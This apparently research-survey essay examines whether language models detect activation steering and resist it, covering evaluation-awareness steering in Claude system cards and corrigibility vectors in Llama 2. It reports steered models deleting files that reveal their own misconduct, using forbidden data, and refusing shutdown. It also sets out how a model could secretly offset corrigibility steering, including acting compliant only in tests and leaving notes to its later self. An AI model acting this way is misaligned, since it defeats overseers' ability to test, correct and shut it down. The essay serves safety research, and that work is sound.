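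In May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes a feature that activates when the model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it. Anthropic turned this feature up, and most answers began to mention the bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate".

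If asked what it imagined it looked like, the model would probably answer that it looked like the bridge. The answer identifies the amplified concept, but it isn't evidence that the model detected the steering.

According to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), Golden Gate Claude didn't seem to be aware of its obsession with the bridge until it had seen itself mention it repeatedly. A commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* recalls that the model often tried to talk about other things and sometimes briefly succeeded, but that in other conversations it was delighted to think about the bridge indefinitely. These are impressions, with no counts of how often each behavior occurred, and people probably remember the most striking conversations best.

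Even if both accounts are accurate, the model could have worked out the problem from its own text, which already contained several out-of-place mentions of the bridge. Neither account compares the steered model with an unsteered copy given the same text, a comparison that McKenzie and colleagues made with Llama.

Models can also report losing control of their words when nobody has steered them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a transcript from training in which the model calculates that a triangle has an area of 24 but keeps writing 48. It writes that the 48 is an accident, adds "I think a demon has possessed me", and finally answers 48. Training had rewarded 48 because the answer key was wrong. Anthropic traced the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model processed the problem.

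Something the model learned in training, rather than an added vector, therefore overrode its calculation. The model repeatedly flagged the error as it appeared in the text but still couldn't correct its final answer. If a steered model wrote the same complaint, readers could easily mistake it for detection of the vector.

### A model trained to behave differently in tests

Developers have reason to steer against evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This steering is relevant to detection because the vector pushes the model toward the false belief that it is not being tested, while the prompt still contains evidence that it is.

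In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests than in deployment. They first trained it on documents saying that it uses Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in a program about what kind of data each variable holds. The documents also said that a particular cue always means the model is being tested. Hua and colleagues then trained the model to write type hints in evaluation settings.

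After extra training, the model that Hua and colleagues studied wrote type hints more often in evaluation settings than in deployment settings. Steering made it behave as if deployed even when the evaluation cue was present. Hua and colleagues had made the vector from the original model, so a vector can change behaviour that a model learns after the vector is made.

This is good evidence that the model did not fully compensate for the steering. It is much weaker evidence about detection, because the use of type hints would change in the same way whether or not the model detected the vector. The model also had no particular reason to resist, since its training had given it a coding habit rather than a goal that steering would interfere with.

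*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering against test awareness made some open models safer and others, notably Qwen3, more willing to carry out harmful tasks. Better behavior from a model steered to believe it is deployed therefore does not necessarily mean that it has detected the steering.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has used the same approach in several pre-release safety assessments. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), researchers chose 14 vectors and subtracted them, one at a time, at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt states that the assistant is being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second states that it is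 talking with a user.

The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something harmful, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, the model said in over 80% of them that it might be in a test, and it never took the harmful action. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common. The rate of harmful actions rose to 8% or 9% at most and stayed between 0% and 5% for most vectors.

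As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random feature vectors of the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced remarks about testing less than subtracting the chosen vectors did, and it produced no harmful actions. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the vector represents, not just on disturbing the model. The control is less exact for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic didn't scale those to a common length.

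On 50 prompts about research sabotage, the unsteered model mentioned testing every time, and steering raised harmful actions from zero to a few percent. On prompts about financial crimes, the unsteered model mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and steering produced no harmful actions. The most likely explanation is that the model's refusal to help with financial crimes never depended on recognising a test, although the result still counts as resistance.

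In one scenario from the published transcripts, company files would reveal the model's own misconduct, and a maintenance window let it delete them without leaving a log. The unsteered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. With the vector for testing subtracted, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing the decision. Anthropic describes this lack of discussion as unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. It suggests that steering may have pushed the model into taking every available action, or may have impaired its reasoning.

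In the other transcript, the researchers subtracted the "fake or suspicious content" feature. The model used data labeled "do not use" and stated openly and accurately that this broke the rules. It attributed this choice to the competitive nature of the task. The prompt did include that pressure, but the unsteered model had refused under the same pressure. Lindsey saw something similar when Claude Opus 4.1 invented reasons for a word whose concept he had injected.

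Neither excerpt contains a remark about steering. Anthropic's account of these experiments doesn't mention whether the model noticed the vectors in any other transcript.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that researchers steered Claude Opus 4.5 at its middle layer, using vectors scaled to a quarter of the average activation length. Some of the vectors came from Hua and colleagues' prompts, and others from the prompt pairs used on Sonnet 4.5 or from sparse autoencoder features. In long simulated conversations, subtracting these vectors usually made the model mention testing less often and misbehave slightly more often.

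Random features had similar but weaker effects in these conversations, so some of the change came from the disturbance itself. In a blackmail scenario, some of the chosen vectors slightly increased harmful actions, but random ones did not. In tests of flattery and of cooperation in deceiving users, some vectors made the model behave worse and others better, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much.

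Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness influences Opus 4.5 less than it did Sonnet 4.5. A model that resisted steering better would also show a smaller change in behaviour, but the vectors did reduce remarks about testing, so they had some effect. The two sets of experiments also used somewhat different vectors and tests, which makes it hard to infer a trend in resistance. The researchers read steered transcripts and found no new, extreme kinds of misbehaviour. They don't report whether any transcript contained a comment on the steering.

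The experiments on Opus 4.6 used four vectors from prompt pairs and steered at every layer, with a strength of one tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. One vector, which contrasts testing with conversation, moderately increased misbehaviour in long simulated conversations, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the developer. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Rates of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero with every vector. Anthropic again doesn't state whether the model noticed the steering.

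The researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but didn't say so. They used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, on 50 random tokens in each answer to the blackmail scenario. Another model then checked the descriptions for signs of this awareness. Steering almost eliminated remarks about testing in the answers. It also substantially reduced the signs of unspoken awareness, but Anthropic reports that they remained fairly common.

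If this is correct, steering can stop a model from remarking on a test without stopping it from recognising the test. The model didn't need to detect the vector to keep recognising the test, because the contrived scenario was still in the prompt and later layers could recognise it again.

It is unclear how much recognition remained, because an answer counted as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions was suspicious. If the oracle wrongly mentioned testing for 2% of tokens, independently of each other, about 64% of answers would count as aware even if the model had recognised nothing. Anthropic gives no rate for this oracle on conversations that aren't tests. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a similar tool to compare simulated tests with real programming work, both unsteered. It found spoken or unspoken awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in the tests, and unspoken awareness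 in about 0.3% of 2,700 turns from the real work.

The steering experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview used three vectors: one for recognising a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for behaving differently when unobserved. Subtracting them modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same vectors, the effect on deception and on omitting important information was slightly larger than in previous models, but still modest.

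Test recognition remains an issue in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 recognize tests at significant rates, and the models don't always mention it when they do.

### A refusal that looks like resistance

In another experiment on Mythos Preview, steering toward a behaviour made it less common. The researchers started from a transcript in which the model searches a computer system for credentials, and steered the model along a feature for "unsafe and risky code". When they subtracted the feature, the model continued the task by ordinary means without considering the search. Adding a moderate amount of the feature also made the search less common, because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

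In some other settings, moderate steering toward the feature made misbehaviour more common, but stronger steering made the model mostly refuse. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that the action is wrong. In this explanation, moderate steering makes the action more prominent, while stronger steering activates whatever normally leads the model to refuse.

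In Anthropic's explanation, the steering vector itself produces the model's alarm, so no detection is required. The model also objected to the task, not to any interference with its activations. Read alone, the transcript could still look like a model noticing and resisting an attempt to make it misbehave.

### Why the lack of remarks is weak evidence

None of these accounts reports how often steered models comment on being steered, or how often unsteered models make similar comments, such as the complaint of possession in the triangle problem.

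Models would probably seldom remark on steering spontaneously, even if they often detected the steering vector. Opus 4.1 seldom showed awareness of an injected concept even when Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. A model that is working through company files and hasn't been asked should mention it less often. If models remarked on steering in 1% of transcripts, a set of 100 steered transcripts would contain no remark 37% of the time.

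The way researchers choose the steering strength could remove some evidence of how models react to steering. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they used roughly the highest strength at which garbled or strange outputs remained negligible. If a comment about intrusive thoughts counts as strange, this rule favours strengths at which the model makes no such comment. For Sonnet 4.5, they also excluded garbled transcripts. That is sensible when measuring misbehaviour, but those transcripts came from the most disruptive steering and might have contained the clearest reactions to it. The published excerpts illustrate misbehaviour, so they aren't a fair sample of reactions to steering either.

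The vectors may also suppress suspicion. Subtracting features for fake content, simulations and illusions should make a model less likely to say that something is wrong, whether the cause is an artificial scenario or an altered activation. Spontaneous reports of steering are therefore especially unlikely in these experiments. A vector for an unrelated topic would not suppress suspicion in this way.

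In all of these experiments, models could often have detected the steering without saying so, and the results would not show it. Researchers used the activation oracle to check whether models recognized a test, which is a fact about the prompt, rather than an intervention. The same method could test for recognition of an intervention if the grader also looked for descriptions of interference and the researchers compared steered transcripts with unsteered ones and with ones steered by unrelated vectors.

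## Whether the findings extend to steering toward corrigibility

Most detection experiments use vectors for words such as "bread", whereas a developer who wants a model to accept correction would use a vector for a disposition. As of October 2026, no research group seems to have published a test of whether a model can detect a corrigibility vector, although informal tests may exist. Any judgement therefore depends on what corrigibility vectors do to a model and how they differ from those researchers have tested.

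### What corrigibility vectors do to a model's answers

Panickssery and colleagues made two vectors of this kind for Llama 2 chat models, one from 290 question pairs about accepting changes, such as a request to use more slang, and the other from 903 pairs in a dataset called "survival instinct". Despite the dataset's name, adding the second vector makes the model more willing to accept shutdown. The researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model to consent to being unplugged. When they added the vector, the model promised not to resist. When they subtracted it, the model refused on the grounds that unplugging would hinder its ability to learn and improve.

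The table shows results for 50 new questions on each behaviour at strengths of −1, 0 and +1. Multiple-choice results are the average probability of the accepting answer, and open-ended results are GPT-4's ratings of acceptance from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour, question type and model size | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes, multiple choice, 13 billion | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
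| Accepting changes, multiple choice, 7 billion | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Accepting shutdown, multiple choice, 13 billion | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Accepting shutdown, multiple choice, 7 billion | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Accepting changes, open-ended, 7 billion | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Accepting shutdown, open-ended, 7 billion | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |

Both vectors were made from multiple-choice questions, and they had large effects in that format but smaller effects on open-ended answers. With the corrigibility vector added, the open-ended rating for corrigibility was still below the middle of the scale. The shutdown-acceptance vector raised the open-ended rating for shutdown acceptance by less than one point.

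In a blog post describing further tests, co-author Alex Turner reports that adding a power-seeking vector made open-ended answers more power-seeking and subtracting it made them less so, according to ratings by Claude 2. Turner also warns that a vector labeled "corrigibility" may not produce the general corrigibility its makers intended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that vectors often lose some of their effect on tasks related to, but distinct from, the ones used to make them. All of these tests measure what a model would agree to, so they don't show whether a steered model would let someone stop it in the middle of a task.

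Corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness remain easy to steer in newer models. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, chose these as the three most steerable behaviours for tests on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models. But the steering vectors also made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, raising the average attack success rate from 1.5% to 12.5% in the Llama model and from 9.0% to 26.8% in the larger Qwen model.

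Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering could raise the success of attacks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour. They attribute this to overlap between the vectors and the activations involved in refusing requests. A corrigibility vector may therefore include some general willingness to comply with whoever is asking, which is different from accepting correction by the people responsible for the system.

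### How a corrigibility vector differs from "bread"

The Gaussian model of detection suggests which features of a corrigibility vector would make it easier or harder to detect. The claims below are inferences from that model, not experimental results.

In the Gaussian model, a push is harder to detect along a direction in which activations on similar prompts already vary a lot. Requests to shut down differ in how reasonable they are, so a model's activations on them probably vary widely along the corrigibility direction. Activations probably vary much less along this direction in conversations about recipes, where accepting correction is hardly relevant. A corrigibility vector may therefore be harder to detect in conversations where corrigibility matters than in those where the vector does nothing useful.

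Steering strength also affects detection. In contrastive activation addition, a strength of 1 adds roughly the average difference between accepting and refusing activations. Suppose that refusing activations average −1 along the vector and accepting ones average +1. Adding 2 then moves a typical refusing activation to +1, the average for accepting ones. An activation that was already accepting moves to +3, which is more unusual. To detect steering that changed the answer, later layers would have to compute from the prompt that the model would normally have refused.

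Concept injection often uses strengths of 2 to 4, which probably push activations further outside their ordinary range. By contrast, adding either Llama 2 vector at a strength of 1 hardly changed the 13-billion-parameter model's performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and 0.64 or 0.65 with it.

A corrigibility vector can also have about the same effect as an ordinary instruction. When Panickssery and colleagues instructed the 13-billion-parameter model to always be willing to accept correction, the average probability it gave the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the vector. If the vector and the instruction also produce similar activations, the activations alone would give the model little evidence of steering. But a steered conversation contains no such instruction, so a model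 could in principle detect steering by comparing its activations with its prompt.

Steering at every token gives a detector more evidence but fewer unaltered tokens for comparison. Panickssery and colleagues leave the prompt unaltered, while Li and Kasneci steer every token. Turner points out that a developer can build the vector into the model by changing a bias term, a constant that a layer adds at every token. The model would then never produce unsteered activations in use. A detector could still compare the steered activations with patterns it learned in the original training, unless training continued with the vector in place.

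The injection layer may also matter. The Llama 2 vectors worked best about 35% to 40% of the way up the network, whereas most detection experiments inject vectors about two-thirds of the way up. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also trained models to detect injections at the halfway point. Gemma 2 9B detected 98% of these, but Llama 3 8B detected only 35%, compared with the 88% it detected at two-thirds. Injecting at a lower layer seems to make detection harder in at least some models, even though it leaves more layers that could respond to the vector.

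Parts of a steering vector may make it easier to detect without improving the steering. Li and Kasneci found one direction in each vector that weakened safety but contributed little to the intended behaviour. Removing it reduced the average attack success rate to 2.3% in the Llama model and 7.5% in the larger Qwen model. An ordinary instruction to accept correction probably wouldn't push activations along that direction, so a detector could use it to distinguish steering from an instruction.

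Sampling error is another such part, because a vector averaged over a limited number of pairs also contains accidental differences between them. The 13-billion-parameter model has 5,120 numbers per token, so if the differences within pairs varied as much as ordinary activations, averaging 290 pairs would leave an error that adds about 5,120/290, or 18, to vᵀΣ⁻¹v. At a strength of 1, this error alone would produce a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4.2, enough for an ideal detector with the exact vector and a 1% false-positive rate to catch about 97% of steered cases. The real error is probably much smaller, because the two versions of each question differ only in the answer letter. With one-tenth of that variance, the ratio would be about 1.3 and the detector would catch about 16%.

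### The "shutdown" vector and other near cases

The closest published example to steering toward corrigibility is a "shutdown" vector in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey made the vector by contrasting two scenarios, explained the experiment to Claude Opus 4.1, and then injected the vector. The model reported an unexpected pattern and correctly linked it to shutdown before the vector had visibly affected its text.

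Lindsey chose the prompts and strengths in this demonstration by hand, so one success doesn't establish a detection rate. The vector also probably represents the topic of shutdown more than a willingness to accept it. A model can represent that topic strongly and still refuse to be shut down. The topic was out of place in a conversation about injected thoughts, but it would be expected in a real shutdown request. Lindsey leaves open whether models can recognise representations of behavioural propensities or preferences.

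Some evidence suggests that models can describe a disposition that a steering vector gives them. Lindsey cites work by Wang and colleagues, who trained a vector to make a model take risks. The model then described itself as risk-seeking. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) interprets the same result as a sign that one direction can produce both a trait and the model's recognition of it. The result doesn't show that the model detected the steering, because it could have given the same answer if it had learned the trait in ordinary training.

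The closest test of detection itself is still an exploratory one by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who used a vector for broad misalignment and found no clear sign of detection. A corrigibility vector might give a different result.

### Registering the change and attributing it to steering

The worry about control is that a capable model could secretly undo steering toward corrigibility. To do this, it would have to detect the change, attribute it to steering, have a goal that conflicts with the steering and survives it, offset the effect, and not disclose having done so. If each of these five conditions had a 70% probability given the earlier ones, the probability of all five holding would be about 17%. The real probabilities are unknown, and some may be high once the earlier conditions hold.

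The best evidence that models can detect steering is that trained models detected up to 95.5% of vectors for new concepts. But their detection depends on the vector's direction, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa note that vectors made for specific behaviours may differ systematically from the ones they used in training. A trained model could therefore miss a corrigibility vector even if it detects a "bread" vector.

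A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could make one copy of a model more corrigible with an instruction and another with a vector, matching their effects on answers. The Llama 2 results show that a close match is possible. The researcher would then ask both copies whether someone had altered their activations. If only the steered copy reported an alteration, it would be detecting something other than its willingness to accept correction.

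Current models are less likely to attribute a change to steering than to notice the change. The models that Singh and colleagues tested often reported an injection when the prompt had caused their unusual state. Opus 4.1 made the opposite mistake when Lindsey's injections led it to accept a planted word as its own. A model steered toward corrigibility could similarly conclude that it doesn't mind correction.

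A more capable model might make up for a weak internal signal of steering with knowledge of how developers work. If the model has learned that developers steer often, it has reason to assign a much higher probability to being steered when it detects the same signal. Since developers publish accounts of their steering experiments, later models could learn about the practice from their training data.

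### A goal that survives the steering

The third condition concerns the model's motive. Suppose a model would avoid shutdown to finish a task. If steering makes it value correction more than finishing, it no longer has a reason to remove the vector. If agents protect their current goals, the model would also have a reason to keep the vector, as the developer wants, because removing it would bring back a goal it doesn't currently have.

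Steering may also work only partly, changing how the model answers questions about shutdown but not the goal that guides its planning. The open-ended ratings for Llama 2 are consistent with this, since they stay far from the top of the scale. But they measure the model's statements, and Llama 2 may never have had a lasting goal about shutdown.

Panickssery and colleagues also steered models after fine-tuning them toward the opposite behaviour, which comes closer to testing whether a disposition can survive steering. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model to reject changes lowered the probability of accepting them from 0.64 to 0.19, and adding the corrigibility vector raised it only to 0.37. On open-ended questions, the vector raised the fine-tuned model's rating from 1.60 to 2.92, slightly above the original model's 2.82. So the trained disposition seemed to disappear on open-ended questions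 but partly survived when measured by the probability of accepting changes.

The trained disposition seems more likely to have survived steering in the shutdown results. After fine-tuning to reject shutdown, the model accepted it with probability 0.35 without steering and 0.34 with the vector added. Its open-ended ratings were 0 either way. However, the fine-tuned model gave the answer it was trained to give on only 64% of the test questions. It may have learned to favour one answer letter regardless of the question, in which case the vector could fail without any disposition opposing it. The ratings of 0 also leave it unclear whether the open-ended answers were sensible refusals.

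*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) provides better evidence that values can survive steering. It studied 53 traits in two open models. The standard method failed to produce a working vector for "evil", but a vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model made the trait appear. Even then, some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. An objection learned in ordinary training can therefore persist while a vector changes behaviour, although this objection was to harmful conduct, not to steering.

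The requirements that the motive survive and that the model register the change can conflict, because stronger steering is easier to detect but more likely to remove the motive. If the signal-to-noise ratio equals α, the ideal detector catches 37% of cases at α = 2 and 95% at α = 4. If the motive disappears at α = 2, a model that still has it will seldom detect the steering. If the motive lasts until α = 5, there is a range of α in which the model could both detect the steering and want to undo it. Parts of a vector that don't help to steer, such as the one that Li and Kasneci removed, would widen this range by making the vector easier to detect without weakening the motive.

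If a developer steers a model only some of the time, the model could use an unsteered period to write instructions for its later self to distrust any sudden willingness to shut down. The text would preserve the motive to resist shutdown even if steering removed it from the model's activations. But the instructions would work only if the steered model followed them, and steering might have removed its reason to do so.

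### Offsetting the effect without disclosing it

An instruction to resist change can partly offset a corrigibility vector. Panickssery and colleagues told the 13-billion-parameter model, "You are not controllable and never allow your human user to change you". By itself, the instruction lowered the probability of accepting changes only from 0.57 to 0.53. Adding the vector then raised the probability by 0.06, to 0.59, compared with an increase of 0.26 without the instruction.

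The result didn't extend to shutdown. When the researchers told the model that it wanted to stay alive above all else, the shutdown-acceptance vector still raised the probability of accepting shutdown by 0.28, the same as without the instruction. With only 50 questions per behaviour, some of the difference between the two behaviours could be chance. A developer could also steer more strongly, and a goal given in a researcher's prompt isn't the same as one the model has on its own.

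The instruction already opposed the steering, so it could have its effect without the model detecting the vector. A strong learned goal could likewise keep a model's behavior much the same without the model detecting the vector. Steering would then fail to make the model corrigible even though the first two conditions of the worry didn't hold.

There is much weaker evidence that models would deliberately compensate for steering. Models trained to detect steering did not resist it. Off-topic text was enough to make Llama-3.3-70B start over, but an ordinary agreement to shut down contains nothing like that. A reasoning model might still notice that its answer conflicts with a plan it wrote earlier and return to the plan, but it would be offsetting the steering through text that a developer could also read.

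The refusals that Zeng and colleagues observed were visible because they appeared in the model's reasoning. But a model can fail to disclose steering without trying to hide anything. In the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied, the signal of an injection faded before it reached the output. Lindsey warns that a model with better access to its own states could learn to misreport them to conceal its objectives.

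Secret resistance is also difficult because a developer would normally check whether the vector works. If the model always offset it, acceptance would stay near 0.57 instead of rising to 0.83, and the developer would see that the steering had failed. To hide its resistance, the model would have to let the vector work in tests and offset it only when shutdown was real. It would therefore need to recognise tests while steered and control when it offsets the vector. Claude models often recognise tests, but no published experiment seems to show a model offsetting a vector selectively.

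## What detection and resistance would mean for steering as a control measure

How much detection and resistance matter depends on whether a developer steers a model to measure it in a test, to restrain it in deployment, or to influence what it learns in training. If a model detects a steering vector, that can invalidate a safety test even if the model does nothing to offset the vector. But a vector used to restrain the same model in deployment may still control it fully.

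### Steering to measure a model

A tester who steers against evaluation awareness uses the steered behaviour as an estimate of behaviour in deployment.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of conversations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If a steering vector hides the test in 80% of conversations, the tester measures a rate of 8%, which is close to the truth. But if the model detects the vector in half of those conversations and concludes that it is being tested, the measured rate drops to 4%. The vector still hides the clues in the prompt, and the model does not counteract it, but detecting the vector is enough to reveal the test.

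Signs of steering are evidence of a test only if developers steer more often in tests than in deployment, as they probably do now. Suppose they steer in 20% of tests and 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and the model has an internal signal that appears in 40% of steered conversations and 1% of unsteered ones. The signal then appears in 8.8% of tests and about 1% of ordinary conversations, so it should raise the model's estimate that it is being tested from 50% to 89%. If developers steered deployed models just as often, with vectors that are hard to tell apart from those used in tests, the signal would not help the model distinguish tests from deployment.

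Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that evaluations based on steering may have a "limited window of reliability". They argue that a tester can remove clues from a prompt but has more trouble hiding a change in activations from the network that processes those activations.

Resistance also makes the estimate too low, because the model still recognises the test. A tester can sometimes see this in the transcripts, if the model still remarks on being tested. But the remarks can disappear while the recognition remains, as may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found, in experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, that a vector's effects on a model's perception and on its behaviour can contradict each other. A tester therefore needs to measure both.

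The usual control, a random vector of the same length, tests whether disturbing the activations is enough to change behaviour. But it can't rule out detection as the cause of a change, because models detect random vectors much less often than concept vectors. If behaviour changes only under the steering vector, that could be because the model detected it. A better control would be a vector for an unrelated concept that the model detects about as often as the steering vector.

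### Searching for strengths that go unnoticed

A tester could instead look for a layer and strength at which the vector works but the model doesn't detect it. One researcher has built a prototype for this search. At each combination of layer and strength, the prototype steers the model while it answers open questions, and a second model scores how strongly the concept shows in the answers. The prototype also checks that the steered model stays coherent and can still answer factual questions. To measure detection, it starts the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and lets the model name the concept.

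The results for Gemma3-27B depended heavily on the concept. With "garlic", almost every setting that scored above 30% for effect also had a detection rate above 90%. With "silk", one setting at layer 29 scored 48% for effect and 0% for detection. Qwen3-32B named the right concept in only one of 14,040 trials, but the vectors hardly affected it, scoring 5.6% for effect at the best setting.

The "silk" result is weaker than it looks. The prototype measures identification rather than detection, and the model could carry a signal that never reaches its answers, as the Qwen model studied by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did. "Silk" was also already among the concepts that Gemma never reported in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. A developer who needs a vector for a particular purpose can't switch to a concept that the model misses.

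The main practical objection is that someone has to repeat the search for every model and every vector. The prototype needed so many resources that its builder tested only three concepts. An updated model may also detect a steering setting that the previous version missed.

Improving the vector by averaging over more pairs of examples may be a better use of the effort. This would reduce sampling error in any model, and sampling error makes a vector easier to detect without helping it to steer.

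### Steering to restrain a deployed model

A developer who steers a deployed model toward corrigibility wants it to accept correction, whether or not it detects the steering. If the model reports to its operators that something is pushing it to accept shutdown, and then accepts shutdown, the steering has worked.

Detection can cause problems even without resistance. The model might distract users with remarks about its state, or treat the conversation as a test and behave unusually well. It might also learn something about how often its developers steer. These problems are minor compared with a failure to shut down, and detection leads to that failure only if the other conditions for secret resistance also hold, including a motive that survives the steering.

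Resistance defeats the purpose of a restraint even if the model doesn't detect the steering. If self-repair cancelled 70% of the push from the corrigibility vector in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, for example, the average probability of accepting changes would rise from 0.57 to only about 0.65 instead of 0.83. The developer would have the same problem if the model resisted the vector on purpose.

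This kind of resistance is easier to find, though. Self-repair doesn't depend on the developer's intentions, so it should weaken the vector in a test about as much as on similar prompts in deployment. The developer can measure the loss beforehand and steer more strongly to compensate, as long as the model stays coherent. For restraint, the argument that the useful range of strengths will close as models improve is therefore a bigger worry than detection alone. In a reply to comments on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the author concedes that better steering methods might keep the range open. Safety would then depend on someone continuing to find such methods, which the author considers worse than having solved the problem.

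### Steering during training

Training allows a third kind of response, in which the weights adapt to the vector. Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on this. It uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as flattery or malice. If a developer has to fine-tune a model on data that might teach it a bad trait, they add the vector for that trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

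A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a model's activations normally have a value of 1 along the trait direction, and fitting the training data requires a value of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 5. If the developer adds a vector worth 6 during training, the total starts at 7, so fine-tuning lowers the weights' contribution from 1 to −1 to reach 5. When the developer removes the vector, the model is left at −1, below its original value.

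In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious advice and had another model score its later answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning with the "evil" vector present, measured once the vector had been removed. A random vector and a flattery vector of the same length left 98% and 95% of the trait in place, respectively.

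The researchers also calculated which way the training data pushed the activations. It pushed them toward "evil" without the vector and away from "evil" with it. After training, the model's own activations lay further from "evil" than those of the original model. The reversed push is only part of the explanation, because preventative steering still gave some protection when the researchers removed that part of the training signal.

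The weights can adapt to steering even if the data contain nothing harmful. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on correct medical answers and on text it had generated itself. Neither dataset taught it bad traits, but with preventative steering its scores for flattery and making things up fell from their ordinary levels to about zero.

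Chen and Arditi also compared preventative steering with steering after training. They taught the model 1,000 new facts, which made it more inclined to invent others. Both methods brought this tendency back to its original level, but they also reduced how well the model recalled the new facts. It answered 93% of questions about them correctly without steering, 79% with preventative steering, and 37% with steering after training.

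Steering can change a model's other behavior even when its knowledge scores barely move. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) audited the method on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using data and vectors for two traits, hallucination and flattery. When steering strength was increased from 0 to 3, MMLU scores varied by only about two points within each series of strengths and coherence didn't fall, but refusal of harmful requests changed a lot. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still hallucinated in most of its answers.

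That change made the model safer, and Tang and colleagues suggest that it partly reversed damage from the hallucination data, which had weakened refusal. The flattery vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with harmful requests did not change overall on one benchmark, fell slightly on another, and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

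### What this suggests for a corrigibility vector

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with a corrigibility vector, so its effects can only be inferred. If a developer adds the vector throughout fine-tuning and then removes it, the model may end up less corrigible than it was before. If the vector stays in place, training may still change the weights so that they contribute less corrigibility themselves, and the vector's effect would shrink as training continues. The developer's own training would cause this resistance, even if the model neither detected the vector nor had any motive to resist it.

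The size of this effect should depend on the training data. Text that the model generated without steering reflects its ordinary level of corrigibility, so adding the vector during training would make the model more corrigible than the text, and training would push back. If the model generates the text while steered and trains on it with the same vector present, the average push should be close to zero, because the steered model already predicts its own answers as well as it can. A developer could also train the unsteered model on those answers, which should move some of the vector's effect into the weights.

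To protect corrigibility with preventative steering, a developer would have to add a vector against corrigibility during training. This might keep training on flawed data from making the model resist correction. But the method doesn't work for every trait. When Grant and colleagues used it against hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Hiding a vector from the model can also make the vector less effective. Training with the vector in place would make steered activations normal for the model, so later layers would be less likely to treat them as unusual. But the same training could adjust the weights to offset the vector. If a software fault later dropped the vector, the model could then resist correction more than one that had never been steered.

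### Control built in from the start

A more thorough option is to train the model with a control signal from the beginning. MANCELLE-3B, the 3-billion-parameter model in *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has two parts. One reads a list of features that the text should or shouldn't have, and the other writes the text. The writing part can read the control signal but can't change it. During pretraining, the features describe the actual next passage, so the model learns to rely on them.

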